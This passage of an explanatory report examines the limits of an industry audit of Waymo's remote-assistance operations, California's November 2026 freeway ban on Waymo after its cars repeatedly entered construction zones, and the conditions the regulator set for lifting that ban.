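The audit is better evidence than a company's own assurance because outsiders saw the work being done, but it has two limits. First, members of the industry wrote the standard, including the definition that separates their staff from drivers. Second, Waymo describes a check of processes, and a company can follow a sound procedure and still have too few staff when many cars request help at once. Waymo measures its operators' correctness and handling time itself, but it doesn't say in its letter whether the auditors examined those results or looked at how long cars waited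 at such times. The San Francisco backlog and the wrong answer in Austin came within weeks of Waymo publishing news of the audit in November 2025.

Future audits could produce an independent error rate by sampling recorded requests and having outside reviewers answer them again.

### California's freeway restriction

California's action against Waymo in November 2026 shows what a regulator can do when a company's fixes fail. The state's stated reason was that cars kept driving into construction zones, not that remote help was slow.

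Waymo's June recall followed 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). The company had since returned to freeways.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

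On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways during both testing and paid trips. It announced the restriction six days later. The department told CBS News that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", which the April rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. Waymo stressed that the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant to how dangerous the cars are, but the definition does not require anyone to have been hurt, and waiting for a collision before acting would endanger workers on foot in a closed lane.

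The restriction was also narrow, and Waymo kept running on ordinary streets. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the DMV suspended all of that company's driverless permits. The April rules let the department instead restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or the weather it can drive in. A regulator that can limit one part of a service may act sooner than one that can only shut it down.

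California's order led Waymo to suspend commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Faster remote help would probably not have kept the cars out of the closed lanes. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it could be deep inside a construction zone before an operator understood the scene. Waymo's June remedy allowed more remote assistance for cars that had already entered a zone.

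The conditions for lifting the restriction concern the car's own abilities. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The reported conditions don't set a required mileage or a permitted error rate, so the department, which has already seen one set of fixes fail within months, will have to judge how much evidence is enough.
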